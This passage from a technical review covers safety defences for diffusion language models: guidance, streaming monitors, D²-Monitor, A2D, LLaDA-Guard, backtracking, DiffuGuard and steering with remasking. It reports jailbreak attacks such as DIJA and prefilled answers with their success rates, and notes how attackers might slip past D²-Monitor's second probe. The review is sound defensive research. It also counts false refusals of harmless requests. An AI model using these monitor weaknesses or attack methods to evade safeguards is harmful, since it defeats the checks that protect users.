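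Intervening at every step instead of every five steps reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 21 to 17 percent but more than doubled the time per picture, from 2.05 to 4.35 seconds. Intervening every six steps raised the share to 34 percent. Han and Lee attribute this to unsafe content spreading between checks, but it is a very large increase for a change from nine checks to eight.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also varies its intervention during generation, but without training a policy. At each step, it either suppresses the unsafe content directly, applies a milder correction if that content overlaps with harmless parts of the prompt, or lets generation return to normal.

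### Wrong forecasts, excessive strength and new harms

A guided generator inherits its forecaster's mistakes. If the forecaster in the three-token example wrongly rates token B at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the new probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29, and the generator chooses the risky token A twice as often as it should. If the forecaster rates a harmless word too low, the text may also become worse without becoming safer.

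Guidance also steers generation toward pictures that its classifier rates as safe, including some unsafe ones that it misclassifies. If a service then filters the finished pictures with the same classifier, the filter will be less effective, because the unsafe pictures that remain after guidance tend to be ones the classifier misses. For example, if the filter normally catches 90 percent of unsafe pictures and guidance halves their number, the filter will catch fewer than 90 percent of the remainder, so more than half as many will get through as without guidance. Using a different classifier for the final check should avoid most of this problem.

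Too much strength distorts the output even if the forecasts are correct. Raising the forecasts in the example to the fifth power gives token B 97 percent of the probability and reduces token C, which leads to a safe text half the time, from 14 to 3 percent. The guided model would write safer text but repeat itself more. In the image tests of *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, pictures from a harmless prompt hardly changed as the strength rose, while those from an unsafe prompt became safer but less faithful. This pattern is better than SLD's because the damage falls mainly on requests the service wants to change anyway.

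Harms that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested DAG only on sexual content, and Safety-Guided Flow's safety tests covered only nudity. Han and Lee's policy covers more categories, but they warn that its probe, which learned from two existing detectors, may miss whatever those detectors miss. The policy also chooses a single strength along one direction, which may not be enough for a prompt that combines several kinds of harm.

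Methods based on example pictures are the easiest to extend, because a developer can add new examples without training anything. However, the push away from each example fades quickly with distance, so it would do almost nothing to stop an unsafe picture that resembled none of the 515 examples. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts the safe denoiser to text, using unsafe passages as the examples.

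## Detecting unsafe text during parallel denoising

Developers designed streaming monitors for text that grows from left to right. In *FreoStream*, Wang and colleagues define the verdict on a token as a function of the request, all earlier tokens and the token itself. Yu and colleagues allow checks at any interval, from every token to once per answer, but each check still covers the text from its beginning up to some point. A monitor that checks every token relies on four assumptions:

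- The text before the newest token is complete.
- Tokens appear in reading order.
- A token stays the same once the model has written it.
- One new token arrives per check.

### A sentence with blanks

Suppose a masked diffusion model writes "The bus does not stop here on Sundays" in four denoising steps:

| Step | Text after the step | New tokens | Complete prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ bus ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ Sundays | 2 | None |
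| 2 | ▢ bus ▢ ▢ stop ▢ on Sundays | 2 | None |
| 3 | The bus does ▢ stop here on Sundays | 3 | The bus does |
| 4 | The bus does not stop here on Sundays | 1 | The whole sentence |

After step 2, half of the sentence is filled in, but a monitor that needs a complete prefix cannot read any of it. If it skips the blanks, it reads "bus stop on Sundays", which is about something else. After step 3, only one word is missing, but without it the monitor can't tell whether the sentence says that the bus stops. Safety advice has the same problem, because a warning and an instruction may differ only by the word "never".

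Blanks also make monitoring slower. A streaming monitor stores results so that it doesn't have to reread earlier text, but those results depend on everything to their left. When "The" appears in step 3, the results for "bus" and every later word are out of date. Rereading a 128-token answer at each of 32 denoising steps means processing 4,096 tokens instead of 128.

The assumption that tokens stay the same holds in ordinary masked decoding. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents this as a weakness, because the model can't correct a word when the context around it changes. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma can revise tokens in the current canvas but not in earlier ones. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) reports two tests, on programming problems, of a method that starts the next block before finishing the current one. In these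 tests, 2.0 and 4.3 percent of the tokens accepted in the upcoming block later changed, or about one token per 32-token block.

### Speculative decoding keeps the order

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up autoregressive models, drafts several tokens at once but still produces left-to-right text. A small draft model proposes the tokens and the full model checks them all in a single run, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains. An early version, described in *Speculative Decoding* (2022), kept draft tokens only until one differed from the full model's choice.

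The usual rule today is more flexible. If the draft model gives a token probability d and the full model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/d)

It goes through the draft from left to right. At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the draft, then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(p − d, 0).

Suppose the draft model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, while the full model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The software accepts half of the "tea" drafts, so "tea" appears 30 percent of the time. It accepts every "coffee" draft and replaces each rejected "tea" with "coffee", so "coffee" appears the other 70 percent of the time, and the output matches the full model's probabilities exactly. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that many systems use a simpler rule, which draws the replacement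 from the full model's ordinary distribution. In this example, "tea" would then appear 39 percent of the time, rather than the full model's 30 percent.

If the full model accepts the whole draft, the software also draws one more token from the same run, as *PACER* (2026) describes, so a five-token draft can add six tokens at once. A streaming monitor can still read these in order, but it has to handle several tokens per check, and a probe has to ignore the hidden states of rejected drafts.

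| Assumption | Autoregressive | Speculative decoding | Masked diffusion, current block | DiffusionGemma, current canvas | Finished blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prefix | Yes | Yes | No | Only in form, since some tokens are random | Yes |
| Reading order | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tokens stay fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes, without editing | No | Usually |
| One new token per check | Yes | No | Usually not | No | No, a whole block |

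### Reading finished blocks

Existing monitors can check a finished answer from a diffusion or autoregressive model because the answer is ordinary text. They can also check each finished block along with everything before it. The main exception is a model that can edit earlier blocks, as LLaDA2.1 can with an optional setting, because the monitor would have to recheck any block that changed.

SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, sends DiffusionGemma's output one finished canvas at a time, so a service can check all 256 tokens before the user sees any of them. Probes can also work at this point because DiffusionGemma processes each finished canvas again from left to right before starting the next, as *Blurring the Block Boundaries* describes. The hidden states from that pass depend only on earlier text, as in an autoregressive model, but a probe would still need to be trained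 on them.

The unfinished canvas is harder to access. With DiffusionGemma, SGLang rejects requests to return token probabilities or to adjust the odds of particular tokens. A monitor that needs those probabilities would have to be built into the server software.

A service can still protect users by holding back each block until a monitor has checked it. The main reason to look for a signal earlier is that the service can then change the block while the model is still generating it.

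### Counting hesitant steps

Liu and colleagues designed D²-Monitor to read a masked model's hidden states at every denoising step. It handles each request as follows:

1. At each step, it averages the hidden states from one layer over all positions. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models, this gives a list of about 4,000 numbers.
2. A linear probe turns the list into a score, called the margin, which is positive for unsafe and negative for safe.
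3. The monitor counts the steps whose margin is within a small distance τ of zero. Liu and colleagues call these hesitation steps.
4. If the count is no higher than a limit λ, every step votes safe or unsafe, and the majority decides.
5. If the count is higher, a larger probe reads all the steps from the first hesitation to the last and decides instead.

Suppose there are eight steps with margins of −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and τ is 0.25. Steps 2 to 5 are hesitation steps. If λ is 3, the larger probe reads those four steps. If λ is 4, a vote across the eight steps gives a verdict of "unsafe" by five to three.

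Averaging over positions solves the problem of order, because the average doesn't depend on which tokens the model commits first. But as with averages over long prompts, a short harmful passage may barely change the result.

The larger probe is either a small neural network or an attention probe that learns which steps to emphasise. Liu and colleagues trained it only on examples with at least one hesitation step. They found these examples by dividing the training data into parts and scoring each part with a linear probe trained on the others, so that no probe scored examples it was trained on. They chose τ so that about half of the examples contained a hesitation step.

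The number of hesitation steps was a good guide to which requests were difficult. On one LLaDA model, the linear probe's F1 was about 90 for requests without hesitation steps and between 55 and 77 for those with the most. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since any linear probe makes more mistakes near its boundary. But counting the steps at which LLaDA itself was uncertain about its next tokens was a poorer guide to difficulty, with F1 falling only to between 75 and 80. Requests with many hesitation steps were also more likely to be adversarial, meaning written to get past safety measures. Adversarial requests made up 67 to 89 percent of the groups with the highest counts, compared with 47 percent of the whole test set.

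#### Results

Liu and colleagues tested D²-Monitor on four LLaDA models with up to 16 billion parameters. They used three public collections of requests: ToxicChat, OpenAI-Moderation and WildGuardMix, which includes many adversarial requests. Each F1 score here averages the scores for detecting unsafe requests and recognising safe ones. The table shows the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The last two columns are for monitors trained on WildGuardMix.

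| Monitor | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, after WildGuardMix | OpenAI-Moderation, after WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step only | 86.6 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| Linear probe, vote over all steps | 87.6 | 76.6 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Best other probe | 87.9 | 87.6 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| D²-Monitor with neural network | 89.5 | 90.3 | 73.2 | 68.9 |
| D²-Monitor with attention probe | 89.3 | 90.1 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
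| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 89.9 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |

Across all the models, D²-Monitor beat the best competing probe by 1.4 to 3.5 points when the training and test data came from the same collection, and by 2.7 to 4.3 points when they came from different ones. It also kept its lead without retraining when the researchers changed the answer length, the number of tokens committed per step, or the rule for choosing which tokens to remask.

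The extra denoising steps seem to account for only a small part of the improvement. Taking a vote of the plain linear probe's predictions across all steps, instead of using only the last one, changed its F1 on WildGuardMix by between −0.7 and +3.0 points, depending on the model. In one test on ToxicChat, running the larger probe on every step instead of just the uncertain stretch of steps lowered the score by only 0.4 points for the neural network version and 0.7 for the attention version. Sending difficult requests to a second probe, and training that probe on similar requests, helped more.

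Llama Guard, which reads the text of the request, did about as well as D²-Monitor on familiar data and clearly better on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 71.6 to 75.3 for D²-Monitor on two LLaDA models. On OpenAI-Moderation, it scored 74.5, compared with 66.8 to 70.5 for D²-Monitor, but it flagged 32.7 percent of the safe requests. It has at least 1,200 times as many parameters as D²-Monitor uses on average.

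The transfer test slightly favoured D²-Monitor because the researchers chose τ and λ using labelled examples from the new collection. On ToxicChat, its F1 varied by 3.3 to 3.5 points across the settings they tried, about as much as its lead over the other probes. A service without labelled examples of its own traffic might therefore find D²-Monitor no better than a simpler probe.

#### The labels describe the request

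The labels in all three collections apply to requests, so none of these tests measures whether LLaDA's answers are safe. The correct verdict for a harmful request is "unsafe" even if LLaDA refuses it, and the correct verdict for a harmless request is "safe" even if LLaDA gives a harmful answer.

The request is present from the first denoising step, so the hidden states may contain everything the probe needs before LLaDA generates any text. Llama Guard's results support this, since it read only the request and did at least as well. Comparing D²-Monitor with a probe that reads only the first step would show how much the later steps add, but Liu and colleagues tested single-step probes only on the last step.

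D²-Monitor also produces its result too late to stop generation early. Its vote covers all the steps, normally 32 for a 128-token answer. In one ToxicChat test, the version with the neural network had a λ of 24, so no request could go to the larger probe before step 25. The attention version had a λ of 4 and could in principle send a request from step 5, but it reads a span of steps ending at the last hesitation step, which isn't known until generation finishes. The researchers start timing the monitor only after generation has finished.

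A developer could change the rule, for example to stop once a certain number of steps had been classified as unsafe. Testing this would require labelled answers, and detection and false-alarm rates for each possible stopping point. The first steps may be the hardest to judge. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured signs of harmful content in LLaDA's hidden states and found them weak early in a block and strong towards the end. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words, by contrast, appear mostly in the early steps.

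LLaDA-2.0-mini, the newest and largest model tested, was also the hardest to monitor. On WildGuardMix, D²-Monitor missed 26 to 27 percent of unsafe requests to this model and flagged 7 to 8 percent of safe ones. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers could try to write requests that cause little hesitation and so never reach the larger probe.

### Training the model to end harmful text

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built detection into the generator itself. They trained masked models to predict the end-of-text token, which normally marks the end of an answer, wherever harmful text would otherwise go.

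In each training step, the software takes a request with its answer, picks a masking rate at random, and blanks out roughly that share of the answer's tokens. If the answer is safe, the model has to restore the original tokens, as in normal training. If it is harmful, the right prediction for every blank is the end-of-text token. If the sentence about the bus were harmful, for example, the model might see

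The bus ▢ ▢ stop here ▢ Sundays

and learn to put the end-of-text token in all three blanks. The random positions prepare it for any order of writing, and the random masking rates prepare it for any stage of denoising.

The end-of-text token is convenient because models already use it to fill unused space after an answer. With other tokens, such as "the" or a symbol the model had never seen, the defence worked about as well, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.2 to between 55.3 and 60.5.

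Jeung and colleagues interpret the end-of-text token's probability as the model's estimate, h, that the text is harmful. The probability of any ordinary word is then roughly

(1 − h) · (the word's normal probability)

If h is 0.9, a word's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05. Guidance uses the same kind of multiplication, but here the model learns to forecast safety during training.

#### Using the token as a stop signal

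The software can save time by checking the probability of an end-of-text token at the leftmost blank in the first denoising step. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software stops generating and the user gets no answer. Checking later positions would be misleading, because end-of-text tokens also follow a short harmless reply such as "okay".

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made refusals six times faster on 520 harmful requests and wrongly stopped 1.6 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. At 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, but the software stopped somewhat more harmless requests. The lower threshold would save little additional compute in ordinary use. If 2 percent of requests are harmful and each would otherwise use as much compute as a harmless one, a threshold of 0.9 cuts total compute by 1.7 percent and a threshold of 0.8 cuts it by 1.9 percent.

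This effectively checks the request, because the answer is still blank. Jeung and colleagues also show that the signal can work later. In one example, the answer seemed harmless at first, and the end-of-text token's probability rose sharply once the text became harmful. But they don't report detection or false-alarm rates for stopping at that stage.

#### How much safer the models became

There is better evidence that the training itself works partway through an answer. One attack in the tests gives the model a partly written answer with harmful text around the blanks, so refusing at the start does not help. The next table shows the success rates for this attack and for disguised requests, and the average over all five types of attack.

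| Attack success rate | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly written answers, before A2D | 82.9% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Partly written answers, after | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests, before | 56.5% | 58.3% | 41.5% |
| Disguised requests, after | 16.7% | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| Average of five attacks, before | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Average of five attacks, after | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

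A2D nearly eliminated the attack that exploits masked decoding, but up to a fifth of disguised requests still got through, perhaps because the model didn't identify them as harmful. Attacks that supplied a partly written answer succeeded at most 3.8 percent of the time, whether the model filled blanks from left to right, from right to left, at random or in order of certainty. Telling the model not to use the end-of-text token did not help attackers either.

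The effect on harmless requests is less clear than Jeung and colleagues suggest. With early stopping off, they report no wrong refusals on XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also say A2D avoids false rejections on 70 longer requests of the same kind. But LLaDA answered six fewer of these after A2D training (47.1 percent, down from 55.7 percent), while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more, and Dream answered fewer than 15 percent before and after. With so few requests, these changes could be due to chance, but the results don't show that false refusals are absent.

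Users may also find the resulting answers confusing. In one example, the model began by agreeing to a harmful request, and the rest of its answer was end-of-text tokens. A service would probably want to replace such a fragment with a clear refusal.

In a small trial, the method also reduced the average attack success rate for autoregressive models, from 27.4 to 4.1 percent for Qwen-2.5 and from 33.8 to 15.0 percent for Llama-3.1. Developers have to retrain the generator to use this method, whereas they can add a separate monitor without changing the generator.

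### Guard models that predict missing words

A guard model based on masked diffusion might be able to read text with blanks directly, since such models learn to predict missing words from the context on both sides. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built the first guard of this type, LLaDA-Guard, by fine-tuning LLaDA on 40,000 examples.

Instead of predicting the label "safe" or "unsafe" directly, LLaDA-Guard tests which label makes the text easier to predict. Its score is

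s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and it flags the text if s is above zero. To estimate each term, the software supplies the label, blanks out 15 percent of the text and measures how much probability the model gives to the missing tokens. It does this three times for each label, averages the results and scales them up to the length of the text. Suppose the average log-probability per missing token is −2.00 with the label "safe" and −1.98 with "unsafe". For a 100-token text, s is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which corresponds to an 88 percent probability that the text is unsafe.

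LLaDA-Guard's average F1 on six public collections of requests and answers was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard, an autoregressive guard, and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard was better than these two at judging an answer separately from the request. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. LLaDA-Guard flagged 6 percentage points more of the answers when the requests were unsafe, compared with 31 points for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two other guards, which use separate instructions for judging answers, hardly changed their verdicts.

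All the accuracy tests used finished text. Lek and colleagues also revealed each request to several guards a tenth at a time, and found that LLaDA-Guard's score rose more smoothly than WildGuard's and Qwen3Guard's. But they revealed the words from left to right, so each guard always had a complete prefix.

It seems possible to adapt the method to half-denoised answers, although Lek and colleagues did not test this. The guard would leave the generator's blanks masked, mask some of the committed tokens too, and compare how well the two labels predict those tokens. On validation data, LLaDA-Guard ranked unsafe text about equally well at all masking rates up to 40 percent, so it can work with incomplete context. However, that test scored the guard's predictions against the hidden words, which is impossible for the generator's own blanks because they have not been filled yet. These blanks also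 tend to fall where the generator is least confident, rather than at random, and one of them may be a "not" that reverses the meaning.

The guard would also have few tokens to score early in generation. If LLaDA has committed 32 of 128 tokens, hiding 15 percent of them gives the guard about five to predict, so the estimate would be very noisy.

The computation required is another obstacle. Each check takes six runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, three for each label. Checking a 128-token answer after each of 32 denoising steps would take 192 runs, six times as many as generating it. Using the same guard to predict the label directly takes only one run, but this lowered its F1 by about four points on average. Checking only after each 32-token block would take 24 runs, but a finished block has no blanks, so an ordinary guard model could classify it just as well.

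## Revising unsafe text during denoising

When a monitor flags an answer partway through, an autoregressive model can stop, start again with different random choices, or delete back to an earlier point and continue from there. A diffusion language model can also remask individual tokens and rewrite only those.

### Taking text back in an autoregressive model

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to restart without an outside monitor. The model writes a reset marker when its answer has become unsafe, and the software drops everything before the marker from the final answer. The model can still read the dropped text, which may help it write a safer second answer.

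In the first stage of training, the researchers cut unsafe answers off at a point where a safety classifier already flagged them, and trained the model to continue with the reset marker and a safe answer. In the second, they trained it to prefer resetting over continuing an unsafe answer, and to prefer a safe answer over a needless reset. After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2 percent of 1,033 harmful requests. After the second, it reset on 49.9 percent, and 1.5 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2 percent for a model trained on the same data without resets.

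When the software drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers 14.4 percent of the time and the backtracking model 2.8 percent. Sampling two answers from the ordinary model and keeping the safer one was still less safe than taking a single answer from the backtracking model. Deliberate attacks were more successful, and the strongest one tested still worked against the backtracking model 37 percent of the time.

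The model reset on half of the harmful requests, although its ordinary counterpart gave unsafe answers to only about one in 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were unnecessary. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on these requests. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests.

Restarting is wasteful if the problem comes late, such as one offensive comment in pages of correct code. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and describes a model that instead repeats the offending passage between special markers, writes a replacement and carries on. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that doesn't repeat the passage. The model writes a command to delete the last x tokens and then continues, which saves about 73 tokens per correction. The software deletes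 the tokens in a small buffer before the user sees the text, so the buffer must be at least as long as the offending passage to hide all of it.

To train this model, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew how much to delete and how the text should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a language model judging each answer:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
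| Safe answer, no deletion | +1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |
| Unsafe answer, no deletion | −1 |

The buffer is essential because a corrected answer gets the same reward as one that was safe throughout, so training does little to discourage the model from writing the harmful passage in the first place.

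On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations, the attack success rate of five models fell from 24–28 percent to 1–2 percent. With the supervised stage alone, it was 14–17 percent. When the researchers blocked the delete command in one model, its rate rose from 1 to 18 percent. Blocking the command only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7 percent, so some of the benefit comes from late corrections. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.4 points, but those tests contain little sensitive text that the model might delete by mistake.

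### Reopening chosen positions

Suppose a draft reads "Take two tablets every hour with plenty of water", and the interval is dangerously short. An autoregressive model has to go back to "tablets" and write the rest again. A masked diffusion model can reopen just the two wrong words:

Take two tablets ▢ ▢ with plenty of water

A draft with a few positions masked again has the same form as a masked diffusion model's training examples, so the model can fill in those positions without new training or a special command.

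The drawback is that the remaining text also influences what the model writes in the blanks. If the request and the surrounding words make the same harmful content likely, the model will probably write it again. A repair method therefore has to choose which positions to reopen and steer the model toward different text there.

Waiting for risky tokens to become safe doesn't work well either. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, by Yejin Lee and colleagues, tracked such tokens in LLaDA. The researchers called a token risky if, when the decoder committed it, the hidden state at its position resembled harmful content more than a threshold based on benign text. When an attack succeeded, 80 percent of risky tokens were still risky 32 steps later and 72 percent after 96 steps. When the attack failed, the figures were 64 and 60 percent. Ordinary decoding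 never changes committed tokens, so these figures describe how the model represents them as the surrounding text fills in. Most risky tokens stay risky in both cases, so a token that stays risky is only weak evidence that the answer will be unsafe.

### DiffuGuard's audit and repair

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, changed the decoding of masked models in two ways, without any training. The first change adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to commit. The decoder normally commits the most confident ones, so a confident "Sure" can beat a slightly less confident "Sorry" elsewhere in the answer. DiffuGuard ranks predictions by

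(1 − α) · confidence + α · a random number between 0 and 1

where α starts at a chosen value and falls steadily to zero by the last step. Suppose "Sure" has a confidence of 0.9, "Sorry" has 0.7, and the decoder can commit only one of them. With α at 0.3, "Sorry" wins 14 percent of the time. Once α has fallen to 0.15, it can't win at all.

Reducing the randomness over time limits the damage to quality. Choosing positions completely at random lowered LLaDA's attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 23.95 to 20.65 percent, but it also cut accuracy on school mathematics from 74.7 to 63.9 percent. With decreasing randomness, the attack success rate was 21.0 percent and accuracy was 71.7 percent.

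The second change is the audit and repair:

1. The software runs the model on the bare request, without any text an attacker has added, and averages the hidden states over all positions.
2. It does the same for the full prompt in the first denoising step.
3. It computes the divergence between the two averages, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. This is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
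4. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the software waits until the first block is complete and turns a random share of its tokens back into blanks.
5. The model fills these in a few extra steps. At each reopened position, the software sets the probability of the old token to zero.

The audit compares two versions of the prompt but does not check the generated block itself. It would miss a harmful answer to a plainly worded request, because the two versions would be identical. It also relies on the software to separate the request from the attacker's additions, which is much easier in a benchmark than in real traffic.

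The repair is also crude, because banning a harmful word from its old position doesn't stop the model from using a synonym or putting the same word one position later. And because the software picks positions at random, it also bans harmless words. If it reopens the "of" in "plenty of water", for example, the model has to put something else there.

Even so, the repair accounts for nearly all of DiffuGuard's effect on attacks designed for diffusion models. Under one such attack, DIJA, the full method cut the attack success rate for LLaDA from 98.65 to 51.92 percent. The repair alone achieved the same reduction, while the randomness alone lowered the rate only to 98.08 percent. For Dream, the full method cut the rate from 99.23 to 6.94 percent. Li, Nie and colleagues report an average reduction from 47.9 to 14.7 percent over four models and six tests, but that result includes the effect of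 a written safety reminder in the prompt. DiffuGuard alone reduced the average to 27.8 percent.

### Adaptive steering and remasking

Lee and colleagues' method combines a more selective repair with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's hidden states as it runs. If the direction is the average hidden state for refusals minus the average for compliant answers, adding it should make a refusal more likely.

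The method uses two directions, both computed in advance from example prompts. The gating direction measures how risky the current state is. To find it, the researchers gave the model harmful and benign prompts with a completely blank answer, averaged the hidden states at the blanks for each group, and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. The steering direction determines which way to push the state. To find it, they compared a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt, blanking out the same 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent of the tokens in each. They averaged the differences so that the direction would work at any stage of denoising.

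At each step, the software averages the hidden states of the committed tokens and multiplies the result by the gating direction to get a risk score s. It converts this into a strength:

g = (s − τ)/δ, limited to between 0 and 1

It then adds the following to the hidden state of every remaining blank:

g · k · r · (steering direction)

Here τ is the score at which steering begins, δ is how far the score must rise above τ for steering to reach full strength, k is the overall strength, and r adjusts for the typical size of the hidden states. For LLaDA, τ is 7. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would give no steering, 8 half strength, and 9 or more full strength. A harmless answer should stay below τ and so proceed unchanged.

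Steering affects only the blanks, so it can't correct a token that the decoder has already committed. To catch unsafe tokens that were committed, the method checks the answer once, after the first 32-token block. A linear probe with about 4,000 parameters uses the block's average hidden state to estimate the probability that the answer is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold (0.12 for LLaDA), the method turns the whole block and 80 percent of the tokens in the user's prompt back into blanks. The model then fills in all these positions under steering, so it largely rewrites the request before answering it.

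#### Results by model

The next table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Prefix and PAP are general attacks, while DIJA targets diffusion language models. Each figure is the average of the rates from two automatic judges.

| Model and defence | Prefix | PAP | DIJA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 41.4% |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 14.1% | 9.8% | 76.5% | 33.5% |
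| LLaDA, steering and remasking | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, none | 41.4% | 5.9% | 74.2% | 40.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DiffuGuard | 15.9% | 9.5% | 74.5% | 33.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, steering and remasking | 4.5% | 4.0% | 71.9% | 26.8% |
| Dream, none | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 35.4% | 34.7% | 56.7% | 42.2% |
| Dream, steering and remasking | 0.2% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 17.3% |

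On LLaDA, steering and remasking stopped the Prefix attack almost every time, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the average attack success rate. DIJA still succeeded nearly two thirds of the time. On Dream, the method made almost no difference.

Removing one component of the defence at a time shows why DIJA is hard to repair. With steering but no check, and therefore no reopening, DIJA succeeded 84.0 percent of the time on LLaDA, hardly less than with no defence. Reopening the first block but leaving the prompt intact gave 82.0 percent, because the model mostly filled the reopened blanks with harmful text again. Reopening the prompt as well lowered the rate to 63.4 percent.

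Checking earlier also worked better. In another test with DIJA, the attack success rate was 59.3 percent when the check came a quarter of the way through generation and 76 percent when it came at the end. Checking after every block instead of only the first lowered the rate from 59.3 to 52.6 percent, but raised the extra computation from 19.5 to 39.4 percent. Lee and colleagues decided that this wasn't worthwhile, though it might be for a service under frequent attack.

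#### The cost to harmless answers

On XSTest's harmless requests, LLaDA's refusal rate rose from 11.5 to 13.8 percent, and Dream's fell from 32.9 to 23.7 percent. But the judge counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was irrelevant, so this test wouldn't detect a false alarm that caused the model to rewrite a harmless request and answer the wrong question.

A mathematics test is more likely to reveal false alarms. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 73.0 percent for LLaDA, from 82.5 to 78.5 percent for LLaDA-1.5 and from 33.9 to 31.7 percent for Dream. Losing 80 percent of the text would almost always lead to a wrong answer, so false alarms on about one in nine problems would be enough to explain LLaDA's drop. But accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500, a harder set, so the detector may be reacting to something particular to GSM8K.

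### Why a defence may not transfer

Dream had less room to improve than LLaDA, which explains part of the difference between them. Dream already resisted the Prefix attack completely, and LLaDA's largest gain was against that attack.

The method also needs its own directions, layers and thresholds for each model. On LLaDA, it measures risk at layer 18 and steers at layer 25, so it can do both in one forward pass. In the published settings for Dream, it measures risk at layer 17 but steers at layer 14. The score would then come too late to use in the same pass, so the method would need a second pass or the score from the previous step. Poor detection is a less likely explanation, because the detector separated safe from unsafe states about equally well on both models, with an AUC of 0.992 on Dream and 0.988 on LLaDA.

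It's also difficult to say how vulnerable Dream was to begin with, because its 35.8 percent under DIJA is the average of 64.3 percent when judged by Llama Guard 4 and 7.3 percent when judged by gpt-oss. With steering and remasking, the Llama Guard 4 figure fell to 60.7 percent and the gpt-oss figure rose to 11.3 percent.

The disagreement is even larger for DiffuGuard on Dream. Three groups have tested this combination under DIJA:

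| Tested by | Requests | Judge | Without DiffuGuard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Nie and colleagues | AdvBench | A language model | 99.2% | 6.9% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 84.6% | 6.0% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 84.0% | 56.0% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | JailbreakBench | HarmBench classifier | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Llama Guard 4 | 64.3% | 60.0% |
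| Lee and colleagues | JailbreakBench | gpt-oss | 7.3% | 53.3% |

Garbled text probably explains much of this. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 68 to 97 percent of Dream's answers with DiffuGuard were broken, meaning empty, repeating the same token or containing stray symbols. Without DiffuGuard, at most 7 percent were. In the last row, 90.5 percent of the answers were broken, so most of those that gpt-oss judged harmful must have been broken too. gpt-oss was instructed to check first whether the model had refused, and garbled text isn't a refusal. DiffuGuard's average of 42.2 percent on Dream is therefore better evidence that it damaged the answers than that it made them more dangerous.

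The test settings differed as well. Yusuf and colleagues followed DiffuGuard's original protocol and generated all 128 tokens as one block, so a repair of the first block could reach the whole answer. Lee and colleagues used 32-token blocks, so the same repair covered only a quarter of it. Different settings may also explain conflicting results on harmless prompts. Li, Nie and colleagues found that DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K by three percentage points, but in Lee and colleagues' rerun it fell from 82.5 to 12.7 percent.

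Even a plain safety reminder in the prompt had opposite effects in two test set-ups. It lowered LLaDA's average attack success rate from 47.1 to 30.4 percent in DiffuGuard's tests but raised it from 41.4 to 50.7 percent in tests by Lee and colleagues. Developers would need to repeat the tests with the exact model, decoding settings and types of request they use, and read some of the answers.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

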